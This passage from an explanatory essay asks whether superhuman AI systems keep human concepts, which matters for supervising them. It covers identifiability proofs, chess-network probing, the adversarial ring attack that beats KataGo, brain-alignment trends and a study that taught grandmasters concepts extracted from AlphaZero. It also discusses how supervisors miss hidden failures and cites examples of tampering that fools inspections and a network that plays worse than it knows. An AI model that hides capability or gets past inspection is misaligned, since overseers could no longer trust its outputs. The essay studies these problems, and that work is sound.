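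Suppose the program in the digits example were a secure cryptographic generator with a much longer seed. Either run would still determine the seed, but no feasible computation could recover it. Measures of information such as entropy ignore how much computation it takes to extract the information. Critics raised this as a gap in earlier versions of the theory, which described what information minds share but not how they encode it. Wentworth agreed, and said encoding had become his main subject.

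A case in the discussion of *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* suggests that translation can be hard even between people, whose brains are similar. Traditional Polynesian navigators keep track of a voyage by imagining a third island, away from the route, and following its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists took this island for an emergency refuge, although it sometimes did not exist. The navigators had great difficulty with the bird's-eye maps that Western sailors use. Both methods get a boat to the right island, so both must contain information about where the boat is, but people used to one method still struggled to understand the other.

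Wentworth and Lorell give a reason to expect something simpler in practice. Every mediating latent determines the natural one, so the natural latent contains the least information of any mediating latent. A system that must pass its predictions through a narrow channel will therefore tend to represent it, and so will a system that must work even when some of its inputs fail. They present this as an intuition and don't prove it. The materials models that grouped the halogens together without learning from human descriptions are more direct evidence that a human concept can appear in a usable form.

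### What equal predictions imply for neural networks

For neural networks, a different line of theory does yield simple translations, though under strict conditions. Identifiability results show how far a model's predictions fix its internal representation. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, studied models that assign probabilities to possible outputs *y* as follows:

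*p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))*

Here *f(x)* is the model's last representation of the input, *g(y)* is a learned vector for each output, and the sum runs over all possible outputs. Most language models have this form, with *y* as the next word or piece of a word.

Suppose two models of this kind make identical predictions. For any two words *a* and *b*, the denominators cancel and

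*ln [p(a | x) / p(b | x)] = f(x) · (g(a) − g(b))*

The left side is the same for both models, so each pair of words gives a linear equation connecting their representations. If a representation has *M* numbers, *M* pairs of words are enough, provided that the vectors *g(a) − g(b)* point in independent directions in each model. This is the diversity condition, and a large vocabulary makes it easy to meet. Solving the equations gives

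*f′(x) = A f(x)*

for an invertible matrix *A*. One model's representation is then a reversible linear change of the other's, so a probe *w* on *f′* becomes a probe *Aᵀw* on *f*.

This is much more useful to a supervisor than "some function", but it applies only to the last layer before the output. It also connects two networks of the same mathematical form, and nobody knows whether human predictions have that form. A superhuman model would also not satisfy the main premise, because it would make better predictions than the models and people it surpasses.

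### Nearly equal predictions

Independently trained models almost never make identical predictions. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that nearly identical predictions don't guarantee similar representations, at least when closeness is measured in the usual way, by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL divergence is the average penalty for using one model's probabilities when the other's are correct. Ordinary training on labelled examples adjusts a model to minimise the same quantity relative to the data.

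Their proof constructs two classifiers that are both confident and correct but arrange their classes differently. Suppose one puts cats beside dogs and the other puts cats beside ships. Given a picture of a cat, both assign "cat" a probability near 1. They disagree about whether "dog" or "ship" is the next most likely label, but both give those labels tiny probabilities, so the disagreement hardly affects the divergence. As the models become more confident, the divergence shrinks towards zero while the representations stay just as different. In one simulation, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, yet a measure of linear similarity that runs from 0 to 1 never rose above 0.001.

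Nielsen and colleagues found something similar when they trained two image classifiers from different starting points. One placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other placed them between cars and horses. The two had almost the same test loss, but their linear similarity was only 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the proof because the representations had only two dimensions, which forces classes into arbitrary arrangements. The models' predictions also weren't especially close, with a divergence of about 1.1. In separate experiments on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar representations, which suggests that size may help in ways the theorem doesn't cover.

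Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, tested what this means for human concepts. They used pictures of birds from 33 classes, each labelled with an attribute such as crest colour. A teacher network learned both the classes and the attributes. Student networks then learned to reproduce the teacher's class probabilities.

Students that minimised KL divergence identified the class 93 per cent of the time, and the teacher 91 per cent. But a linear probe could read the attribute correctly from their representations only 6 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the teacher and 3 per cent for guessing. Other students matched the teacher's logits, the raw scores *f(x) · g(y)* before the model converts them into probabilities. They classified equally well, and probes read the attribute correctly from their representations 72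 to 75 per cent of the time.

Matching logits works better because it gives weight to unlikely answers. Lowering an option's probability from one in a million to one in a billion changes its logarithm by about 7 but barely affects the KL divergence. The teacher's knowledge of crests evidently showed up mainly in how it ranked wrong answers. Nielsen and colleagues prove that a small average difference in logits does guarantee that representations are similar and that concepts a linear probe can read survive.

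A small KL divergence also gives a guarantee, but only if every option's probability is at least some minimum *τ*, and the bound then includes a factor of 4(ln *τ*)²/*τ*. For a vocabulary of 50,000, *τ* can't exceed 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million, which makes the guarantee useless in practice for language models.

The bird experiment was small, and nobody has repeated it with large language models. Those models often have linearly similar representations even with ordinary training, and something besides the closeness of their predictions must explain that similarity. Still, the experiment contradicts the idea that a model must have a concept if it performs as well as another model that has it.

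### Who chooses the parts

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem also assumes that both agents divide the world into the same parts, and a different division can make a natural latent disappear. Suppose two particles are either both near +5 or both near −5 on a line, with small independent errors that follow the same bell curve. If the parts are the two positions, "which side" is a natural latent, because it can be inferred from either position and the positions are independent once it is known.

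A physicist could equally describe the particles by their average position and the distance between them. Only the average reveals which side the particles are on, and the two quantities are independent, so there is no dependence left to explain and the natural latent is trivial. Both descriptions contain the same information, and physicists use both.

Wentworth replies that the physical world strongly favours some divisions. Causes act locally, so it makes sense to treat nearby patches of space and time as units, but not to define variables that mix five distant patches. How an agent describes each patch internally doesn't affect the result. This is a good answer for trees and gears, which occupy definite places. But physicists find averages over distant bodies useful, and it is less clear how the answer applies to a debt or a promise, which has no particular place.

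The information that parts of a system share also depends on scale. Parts of a gearbox carry information about a gear's rotation, but the rotation has no detectable effect in another galaxy. Critics of the earlier theory objected that its theorems described what survives at infinite distance, whereas people's concepts are useful at ordinary distances. The 2025 theorem largely meets this objection because it applies to any two parts, with explicit errors. However, the result then depends on which two parts someone picks. For a given pair, natural latents are unique up to relabelling, but nothing ensures that a person and an AI will care about the same pairs.

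### When one theory replaces another

The history of science is a good test, because later theories predict better than earlier ones. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that natural latents could show which scientific concepts will survive in later theories. If an old theory correctly predicted two parts of the world, and a new theory explains all the dependence between them, then the old theory's natural latents must be functions of the new theory's variables.

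An astronomer can calculate Jupiter's mass, for example, from the orbit of either of two moons, so the mass is redundant between the orbits. Einstein's theory of gravity must also account for both orbits, and its variables determine, to an excellent approximation, the mass that Newton's theory gives.

Philosophers of science have long doubted that translation between theories is this clean. On Ernest Nagel's classic account, an old theory reduces to a new one if its laws follow logically from the new laws, together with principles that connect the two vocabularies. Even textbook cases don't meet this standard. Galileo held that falling bodies accelerate at a constant rate, but in Newton's theory the rate depends on the distance from the Earth's centre. It changes by about 0.003 per cent over a fall of 100 metres, and at a height of 400 kilometres it is about 11 per cent lower than on the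 ground. Galileo's law therefore follows from Newton's theory only approximately, and only near the surface.

A concept's role can also change from one theory to another. In Newton's physics, the mass of a whole is the sum of the masses of its parts. In Einstein's, a sealed box of gas gains a little mass when it heats up, although it contains the same molecules. Some philosophers, notably Paul Feyerabend, concluded that the word "mass" means different things in the two theories.

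This objection is weaker when applied to supervision, because a supervisor doesn't need the AI to share a whole theory of mass. The AI only needs a variable that gives the right figure in the cases at hand, which the theorem provides. But the history shows that the figures agree only within a limited range. A label that people learned to apply in familiar conditions may match the AI's variable there but not elsewhere, just as Galileo's constant is accurate near the ground but not far above it. Supervisors of a superhuman system would often work outside familiar conditions.

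A related objection concerns temperature, the favourite example of a natural latent. In a gas, temperature corresponds to the average energy of the molecules' motion, but in a magnet or in radiation it corresponds to something else, so no single definition in terms of particles covers every case. This is a minor problem, because a natural latent is defined by what separate parts share, whatever they consist of. A more serious problem is that somebody has to choose the size of the parts and the length of time. Three molecules are too few to give a useful estimate of the temperature, and no container keeps its heat over a long enough time. A wide range of choices gives the same answer for temperature, but nobody has shown that this is true of most human concepts.

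### Trees, justice and human values

In the discussion of *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, one participant argued that a human concept will be natural only if it depends mostly on the thing it describes. "Tree" probably meets this condition, but "justice" may not, because people's idea of it also depends on social instincts with a long and partly accidental evolutionary history. An AI could understand everything about how groups cooperate and still not arrive at the human concept of justice.

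Another participant argued that concepts depend on what people want to do. American law once held that a landowner owned the space above the land to an indefinite height. When aeroplanes made this inconvenient, the law and the concept of owning land both changed, although no new fact about land required it.

Wentworth accepts that needs and surroundings affect which concepts people use. A tribe on an equatorial island may have no concept of snow. But because he thinks natural concepts are discrete, he expects people to be able to refer to the same one even if they know little about it. When people first saw wood cells under a microscope, they learned something new about trees rather than concluding that they had been looking at some other kind of thing. If an AI's concept of a tree is related to the human one in the same way, the AI's greater knowledge needn't prevent it and humans from referring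 to the same thing.

He also accepts that people can make a concept natural by using it. Money is a clear example, since anyone who wants to predict what happens in a city needs to know about prices. The theorem explains why use can have this effect. Suppose 2,000 people judge whether various bargains are fair, and a researcher splits them at random into two groups. The researcher can learn the majority view about each bargain from either group's answers, much as one can learn which way a coin is biased from either batch of flips. An AI that explains why the two groups agree must have a variable that determines the majority view.

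That guarantee covers what people call fair, which may differ from what is fair, just as the owners might say the diamond is there when it is not. It also holds only for an AI that has to predict people, and only where people agree. If the groups came from cultures with different ideas of fairness, neither group's answers would reveal the other's, and the concept would no longer be redundant. Wentworth considers such differences the main reason to doubt that human values are natural. He is more confident, at 85 per cent or above, that the things people value are natural. An AI may therefore be more likely to share human concepts of a child, a home or an injury than human views of how much each matters.

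## Whether human concepts persist in systems that surpass people

Step 5 is the claim that a model that surpasses people keeps their concepts and adds to or refines them. Board games are the best test so far because the top programs have outplayed the best people for years and players have precise names for patterns on the board.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself, given the rules but no human games. Its neural network takes a position, assigns a probability to each possible move and predicts the result. A search procedure uses these outputs to explore continuations, and the combination plays better than any person. An image classifier may have a unit for dogs only because people labelled the dogs in its training data, but human labels can't explain a human concept in AlphaZero.

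McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, used probes to look for human chess concepts in the network. They defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to each position. Many of their concepts came from Stockfish 8, a chess program with a handwritten evaluation formula that scores features such as king safety, threats and mobility separately. They wrote another 116 themselves, such as whether a player has a fork, in which one piece attacks two others. For each concept, they trained probes on 50,000 to 100,000 positions from human games, at every layer of the network and at many points during AlphaZero's training.

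A position contains the information needed to find a fork, so a probe might succeed only because the concept is easy to read from the board. McGrath and colleagues therefore trained probes on the raw board as well, and found that many concepts were easier to read from the network. After 64,000 of the million training steps, a probe on the tenth of 20 layers accounted for more than three-quarters of the variation in Stockfish's overall evaluation. For a wide range of concepts, accuracy rose steeply early in training and then levelled off. A second training run gave similar results.

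This training history is good evidence for step 5. A single network went from random play to great strength, and many of the concepts that became readable during training were still readable at the end. But the network is weaker without its search procedure, so the probes didn't examine everything that makes AlphaZero superhuman.

Stockfish's score for material imbalance, which concerns the value of unequal sets of pieces, was an exception. It became harder to read from the later layers after about 100,000 training steps. An earlier analysis of AlphaZero's games had suggested that it valued such imbalances differently from Stockfish, so training may have revised this concept. A few other concepts, such as the number of pawns on the same colour of square as a bishop, were never easy to read, perhaps partly because the probes could use only a small share of the activations.

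Some of the probes' errors came from how people had defined the concept. McGrath and colleagues looked at the largest errors in predicting Stockfish's overall evaluation. In all 12 cases where the probe rated White higher than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can leave out such a capture because its search will play the exchange out, but AlphaZero's network apparently accounts for it.

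McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't show whether the network uses a concept or whether the probe has found something merely correlated with it. Later researchers have mostly studied chess networks that anyone can download. Jenner and colleagues showed in 2024 that one of these, Leela Chess Zero, represents future moves in a winning line and relies on them when choosing its next move. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) used AlphaZero itself to address a different question, extracting chess concepts from it that don't appear in human games.

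### Concepts that fade in later layers

McGrath and colleagues also noticed that probes for threats and for differences in material did best at an early layer and much worse near the end of the network. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found a similar decline in another chess network. They drew a much stronger conclusion, that early layers represent chess as people do while the later layers that produce strong play drift towards "alien" representations.

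They studied a transformer with 270 million parameters and 18 layers, which plays at grandmaster level without any search. They chose six strategic concepts:

- open files and diagonals;
- knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to drive away);
- control of the centre;
- pawn play in the centre;
- the advance of the pawns on the queen's side;
- the advance of the pawns on the king's side.

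The main dataset had 1,500 standard chess positions that experts had sorted by concept. A second dataset, created for the study, had 240 positions, 40 per concept, from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-rank pieces at the start so that memorised openings are useless.

Lomasov and colleagues' best probe recognised the concepts in standard positions with about 80 to 85 per cent accuracy in the early layers. By layer 15, accuracy had typically fallen to between 50 and 65 per cent, where 50 per cent is no better than guessing. Probes trained on standard positions also did worse on Chess960. For knight outposts, the best probe's accuracy fell from 84 to 72 per cent. The researchers describe the overall loss as 10 to 20 per cent, but their results for individual concepts and probes show falls of only 1 to 12 percentage points.

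Probe accuracy should fall somewhat on Chess960 if the network relies partly on familiar arrangements, and the network also plays much worse there. But a probe trained only on standard positions can fail on unfamiliar ones even if the network doesn't. Training probes on Chess960 alone didn't settle the question, since 240 positions are very few for a probe that reads 1,024 activations.

The decline across layers has a simpler explanation than the network using concepts alien to humans. The network's developers trained it to predict Stockfish's evaluation of a move. Once the network has computed an outpost's effect on that evaluation, its later layers no longer need to represent the outpost separately. McGrath and colleagues gave a similar explanation for AlphaZero, but they also thought the later layers might still hold the information in a form that a linear probe can't read.

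The probes could also have missed concepts that were still present. The network processes a position as a sequence of 79 tokens, and two of the three kinds of probe read only the token from which the network predicts its evaluation. The third kind read every token but did worse, with accuracies of 57 to 67 per cent on standard positions. Since its input included everything the other probes read, its low scores probably reflect a poor fit rather than missing information.

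Lomasov and colleagues also don't report how well a probe does on the raw board, so it isn't clear how much of the high accuracy in the early layers comes from the network's own processing. They compared layers within one network, not weaker networks with stronger ones, so their results can't show that a network loses human concepts as it improves. A concept that a probe can read at layer 5 is still available for supervision, even if it is harder to read by layer 15.

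### Chess networks that know more than they play

Evidence from Leela Chess Zero, which learned from self-play as AlphaZero did, also counts against the idea that late layers are alien. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, passed each layer's activations through the network's output stage to find the move it would have chosen if it had stopped there. In many puzzles with one clearly winning move, a middle layer yielded that move but the complete network chose a different one.

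Most of these lost solutions began with a sacrifice or another forcing move, and the network usually replaced them with a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues measured how much each layer favoured familiar concepts such as king safety and threats, and found that the late layers increasingly favoured safety over aggression. When they adjusted the activations to counter this preference, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had got wrong. Human concepts therefore described part of what the late layers were doing and gave the researchers a way to change it. Leela is a different network from the one that Lomasov and colleagues studied, so this doesn't directly refute their results, but it shows that strong play doesn't require late layers that people can't understand.

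A network can also represent a concept and play as if it didn't. Maia-2 is a chess network that predicts the moves of human players at a chosen level of skill, including their mistakes. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, studied positions where it blunders at low skill settings but finds the best move at high ones. Probes for 172 concepts were about 96 per cent accurate, and their accuracy hardly changed between settings. When the researchers retrained only the output layer, the network's rate of finding the best move at the lowest settings rose from 14.4 to 82.8 per cent, so the earlier layers already held the knowledge needed for a better move.

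Maia-2 imitates people and isn't superhuman, and changing its skill setting doesn't change its weights. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what happens as a network becomes more capable. It does show that poor moves are weak evidence that a concept is missing, which matters when interpreting the failures in Go.

The best layer to probe may also change. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, switched off parts of Maia-3, a newer network of the same kind, one at a time to find which ones affected its scores for particular moves. At higher skill settings, the parts that mattered were deeper on average. For knight forks, they were nearly one layer deeper, out of eight. He measured where the network computes its preference for a move, not where a probe can read the concept, but the result is a reason to search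 every layer again whenever a model or its settings change.

### The blind spot in Go

The clearest evidence against step 5 comes from Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid. Connected stones form a group, and the empty points next to it are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty, so much of the skill is judging which groups are safe.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). Amateurs can beat this attacker, but it beats KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then surrounding and capturing the ring. The attacker won 97 per cent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which normally makes KataGo much stronger than any human player. Even when KataGo examined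 ten million positions per move, it lost 36 of 50 games.

KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often fell only one move before the capture. People can see the danger much sooner. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the attack from game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90 per cent of games without help from a computer. Others have since used it against several strong programs, so the weakness isn't limited to one network.

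KataGo's developer has suggested that the network estimates whether a group is safe by passing information from each stone to its neighbours and adding up the liberties or other signs of safety. This process ends on an ordinary group, but on a large ring it could keep going round and count the same liberties several times, making the ring seem much safer than it is. Such a method would still give the right answer in almost every normal game, because large rings are rare and often safe anyway.

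If this is right, KataGo learned a substitute for the human concept of a safe group, rather than learning the concept itself and later losing it. The substitute agrees with the human concept on nearly all the positions that arise in self-play. This matters for step 5 because a language model that learns from human writing starts with many human concepts and might keep them as it improves. A program that learns only from self-play has to discover those concepts, and may stop at something that works nearly as well.

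Another superhuman Go program, ELF OpenGo, also had a gap in its basic knowledge. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) notes that the program often mishandled ladders, long zigzag chases that beginners learn early. *Extra Networks*, a page on KataGo's site, acknowledges that Go networks in general are relatively weak at handling very large groups. Like the models of matter that did badly on unfamiliar molecules, these programs are least reliable on positions that were rare in their training.

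### Attempts at repair

The essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* presents KataGo's weakness as evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis, but leaves open how serious the weakness is. KataGo might nearly have the right concept, with one or two errors that a little extra training would fix, or it might have so many errors that a new attack could always exploit another one.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three repairs. One was already part of KataGo's training, which now started a small share of practice games from positions with rings. This stopped the original attack, but Tseng and colleagues trained a new attacker that won 56 per cent of games against a version from May 2024, even when KataGo examined more than 65,000 positions per move.

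Tseng and colleagues also alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The final attacker still won 42 per cent of games at the same amount of search. They then replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from nearby points, with a vision transformer, which can connect distant points directly. This version lost 78 per cent of games to a ring attack, so the convolutional design is unlikely to be the sole cause of the weakness. They think self-play is a likely cause, because a program that plays only itself may never reach positions that expose its mistake.

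A network that mixes the two designs has done better. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024), it reduced an attacking program's success rate from 70 to 24 per cent and more than halved the error in recognising circular patterns. But 24 per cent is still a high loss rate against a weak player, and Tseng and colleagues repeatedly found that resisting one attacker didn't protect a program against a newly trained one.

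The attempts to repair KataGo suggest an answer between the essay's two possibilities. Most of the reliable new attacks also used rings, which suggests one persistent gap more than many unrelated ones. But KataGo didn't learn the general concept from many examples. Small changes to the size of the ring or the stones inside it were enough to make the training fail, although people find the variants about equally easy to handle.

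Tseng and colleagues conclude that the programs "fail to represent a feature" that amateurs learn easily. That may be right, but most of the evidence concerns how the programs play and how they rate their chances, and the experiments with Leela and Maia-2 show that a network can represent things its output doesn't reveal. Wang and colleagues looked inside KataGo, comparing its activations on two positions that differed by a single stone, which made the ring complete in one and broken in the other. They found strong differences in a few channels at one layer, so the network evidently registers something about the ring. But the comparison doesn't show whether a probe could read from those activations that the ring is about to die, which is what matters for the retention claim.

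A supervisor who used KataGo's own estimate of its chances of winning as a measure of safety would have had almost no warning. Ordinary test games wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because the program's substitute for the human concept works so well in them. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many players, including professionals, had studied with it before Wang and colleagues found the weakness by deliberately searching for one.

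### Whether stronger models become more like people

Few systems outside games clearly surpass people across a whole domain. Researchers can instead measure whether models become more similar to people as the models improve. If this similarity rose steadily, one might expect it to keep rising beyond human performance.

One approach uses a scanner to measure blood flow in people's brains as they read or listen to a text, and runs a language model on the same text. Researchers fit a linear map from the model's activations to the brain responses and test how well it predicts responses to new text. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 such studies and concluded that they support the Platonic representation hypothesis. In one of these studies, Antonello and colleagues found that predictions improved by the same amount with each tenfold increase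 in model size.

Other studies in the review make this conclusion less secure. Larger models usually have wider layers, which give the linear map more numbers to work with. Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same width and design, and found that the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Width affects CKA scores in a similar way. Hosseini and colleagues found that a model's similarity to brain responses was close to its maximum after training on 100 million words, an amount a child might hear. Training on billions more made the model better at predicting text but hardly any more similar to the brain.

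In vision, the trend appeared to reverse as networks became more accurate. Early studies found that networks which classified photographs more accurately were also better at predicting the activity of neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognising objects. *Performance-Optimized Deep Neural Networks Are Evolving into Worse Models of Inferotemporal Visual Cortex* (Linsley et al., 2023) found that this no longer held for newer networks. As their accuracy rose, they got worse at predicting recordings from monkeys and increasingly relied on different parts of the image from those that drove the neurons. Networks trained to attend to the parts that people find important avoided this trade-off, so the decline was a result of how developers had trained the networks, not an unavoidable effect of higher accuracy.

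Two papers from 2025 also found trends other than a peak followed by a decline. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, by Gokce and Schrimpf, examined more than 600 models trained under controlled conditions. As the models grew, their similarity to neural recordings levelled off, while their similarity to the way people and monkeys recognise objects kept rising. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence Between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, by Raugel and colleagues, found that versions of one vision model, DINOv3, were more similar to human brain recordings when they were larger or had more training. The trend thus depends on the models, their training and the kind of similarity measured.

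Human judgements of visual similarity give equally mixed results. *Do Better ImageNet Classifiers Assess Perceptual Similarity Better?* (Kumar et al., 2022) compared networks with people who had judged which of two distorted image patches looked more like the original. Agreement rose with classification accuracy up to a point and then fell. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler et al., 2023) used judgements about which of three objects is the odd one out. Network size made almost no difference to agreement, while training data and objective mattered more. A linear transformation learned from human judgements substantially improved agreement, even on judgements from other datasets. Many networks evidently had much of the information behind people's choices but weighted it differently.

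### Reading times

People spend longer reading words they don't expect. A language model's surprisal for a word is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave the word in advance, so researchers can test how well surprisal predicts reading times. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Why Does Surprisal from Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit to Human Reading Times?*, found that larger models predicted text better but reading times worse. In a companion study, they found that most models predicted reading times best after training on about two billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and that further training made the predictions worse.

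Names account for much of the mismatch between large models' surprisal and human reading times. A small model might give the surname of a little-known chemist a probability of 1 in 1,000, or about 10 bits of surprisal, while a large model that has memorised similar passages might give it 1 in 4, or 2 bits. A human reader still slows down at the name, so the small model predicts reading time better. The large model differs from the reader because it has memorised more text, and there is no reason to think it has lost the concept of a chemist.

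*Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (Kuribayashi et al., 2025) showed that the result also depends on which layer the predictions come from. Earlier studies had used a model's last layer. With predictions from the middle layers, larger models matched human reading data as well as smaller ones did, or better. As with the chess networks, information that seemed to have disappeared at the output was still available earlier in the model.

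### Extrapolating past human performance

None of these trends can safely be extended to superhuman models. The early results in vision would have suggested that better networks would keep becoming more like the brain, and the rising part of the curve showed no sign of the later decline. A logarithmic rise can't continue forever, since a correlation can't exceed 1 and noise in brain recordings keeps the measurable maximum below that. A falling curve is also hard to extend, because a different layer or training method can change its direction.

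Even a reliable forecast of overall similarity wouldn't settle whether human concepts persist. The network that predicts which dogs will go lame might represent two dogs very differently when people see no difference between them. Its similarity to human judgements would then fall as it improved, even if "dog", "old" and "overweight" remained as easy to read from it as before. A high similarity score also wouldn't show that the model had a rarely used concept such as tampering, just as it doesn't when researchers compare two models.

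Researchers would learn more by choosing particular concepts in advance and probing for them in every layer of a series of models that ranges from well below human performance to well above it. McGrath and colleagues came close to doing this for chess by following AlphaZero through its training, and their results suggest that it retained many common concepts. But they tested their probes on positions from human games. The Go programs show why the test must also include positions that rarely occur in such games, where a human concept and a convenient substitute lead to different answers.

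## Whether people can grasp what a superhuman system knows

Probes can show that a chess network represents forks and king safety, but not what else it has learned. The coverage claim is that human concepts can describe the rest too. Taken strictly, this is probably false of any system that outplays every human, because some of its skill likely rests on patterns nobody has named. How much this matters to a supervisor depends on how well people can understand and use such patterns once they encounter them.

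### Four grades of concept

A model's concepts fall into four rough grades.

| Grade | What people can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Labelable | Mark whether the concept is present, without the model's help | A fork in chess |
| Learnable | Recognise it after studying examples that the model supplies | A plan that AlphaZero favours and grandmasters overlook |
| Checkable | Confirm the results, but not explain them | Which dogs will go lame within a year |
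| Opaque | Neither learn the concept nor check the results | A theft that relies on unknown physics and fools every inspection |

A concept's grade can differ from person to person. A club player labels forks at a glance, while a beginner has to learn them first. Grades also change over time. If a vet worked out what the lameness predictor was responding to, other vets could learn to see it too.

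With a checkable concept, the owners can count how often the predictor is right across many dogs, but they have to wait a year to find out whether it was right about any one dog. Waiting to see the outcome would not help someone deciding whether to run a program that could do irreversible damage. A learnable concept is more valuable because people who have mastered it can judge a new case in advance. A looser coverage claim, that people can learn whatever concepts they lack, would therefore still be useful.

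### Extracting plans from AlphaZero

*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, by Lisa Schut and colleagues, later published in *PNAS*, is the most direct test of the looser claim. The researchers tried to teach four of the world's best chess players concepts extracted from AlphaZero.

Each of AlphaZero's searches leaves behind one preferred line of play and many rejected ones. Schut and colleagues assume that some concept explains the preference, and that it corresponds to a direction *v* in one layer's activations. Let *z⁺ₜ* be the activations at step *t* of the preferred line and *z⁻ₜ* those at the same step of a rejected line. They look for a direction that satisfies

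*v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ* for every step *t*

and choose the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which leaves most of them at zero. (A vector of zeros would satisfy the condition trivially, so a working version has to require some gap between the two sides.) If the plan is to prevent something, the inequality runs the other way.

Suppose a layer had only two units. The preferred line produces the activations (3, 1) and then (4, 1), while a rejected line produces (1, 1) and then (2, 2). The direction (1, 0) satisfies the condition at both steps, but (0, 1) fails at the second. Real layers have thousands of units, and many directions would satisfy the condition. The researchers therefore added further rejected lines that branched off at different points, which makes *v* less likely to blend unrelated concepts.

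They first tried the approach on human concepts, using labelled positions. At layer 19, the last before the network splits into one part that chooses moves and another that predicts the result, the condition held in 99 per cent of new cases for the presence of particular pieces, 92 per cent for strategic themes and 76 per cent for Stockfish's concepts. When they pushed AlphaZero's activations along the direction for a strategic theme, it solved more puzzles on that theme. The network therefore appears to use at least some of these directions, which a probe alone couldn't have shown.

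### Filtering for what is teachable and new

Most of the directions this method finds are useless because they repeat familiar concepts or apply to only one position. To favour advanced ideas, Schut and colleagues started with positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move.

The researchers then tested whether each concept could be taught to another network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20 per cent of the positions that illustrated the concept. They trained it to imitate the finished program on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. Students improved much more after training on these positions than after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

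To test for novelty, the researchers recorded the network's activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from games between top human players. They then computed each set's rank, the number of independent directions needed to describe it. At layer 19, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games. The ranks of the raw boards were nearly equal, at 728 and 730. A candidate passed if the main directions from AlphaZero's games always reconstructed it better than the same number of directions from human games. This removed another 27.1 per cent, so about 17 in every 1,000 original candidates survived both filters.

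The rank comparison is weaker evidence of superhuman concepts than it looks. Both figures come from AlphaZero's network, so they show that its own games produce about 5 per cent more variety in its activations than human games do, but they don't measure what people know. A grandmaster may understand an idea but seldom get to play it, because opponents avoid positions that allow it. Rank also isn't a count of concepts. If the network multiplied its measure of space by its measure of king safety, the product could add a new direction, though any chess player could understand it.

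### Teaching the grandmasters

The four players included Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, and Dommaraju Gukesh, who later became one. Each player first solved puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Multiplying the study's percentage scores by the number of puzzles at each stage gives the following counts.

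| Player | Before study | After study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together, the players gave 13 correct answers out of 52 before study and 24 after. All four improved, but the fourth player solved only one more puzzle. The puzzles before and after study were different, so some of the change could come from differences in difficulty.

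The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. When Schut and colleagues taught networks, they compared lessons on a concept with lessons on random AlphaZero positions, but they made no such comparison for people. The grandmasters may have learned particular concepts or just AlphaZero's general tendency to play quiet moves that gain space, which would help with almost any of the puzzles. A second group that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games could have distinguished between these explanations.

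Scoring players by whether they chose AlphaZero's move can misjudge what they understood. Players got no credit for finding an equally good alternative, but they did get credit for guessing AlphaZero's move for the wrong reason. The grandmasters also often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the final puzzles and then chose another, so the scores may understate what they had noticed.

In one of the more successful cases, a player went from solving none of a concept's four puzzles to solving two. In one of these puzzles, White had to advance a bishop, provoke a pawn move and then retreat. The pawn move weakened Black's king enough that, in one continuation, White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. The grandmaster had developed the bishop directly to its final square, but called the provocation "clever" after seeing AlphaZero's line. Other comments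 described moves as "something new" and "not natural".

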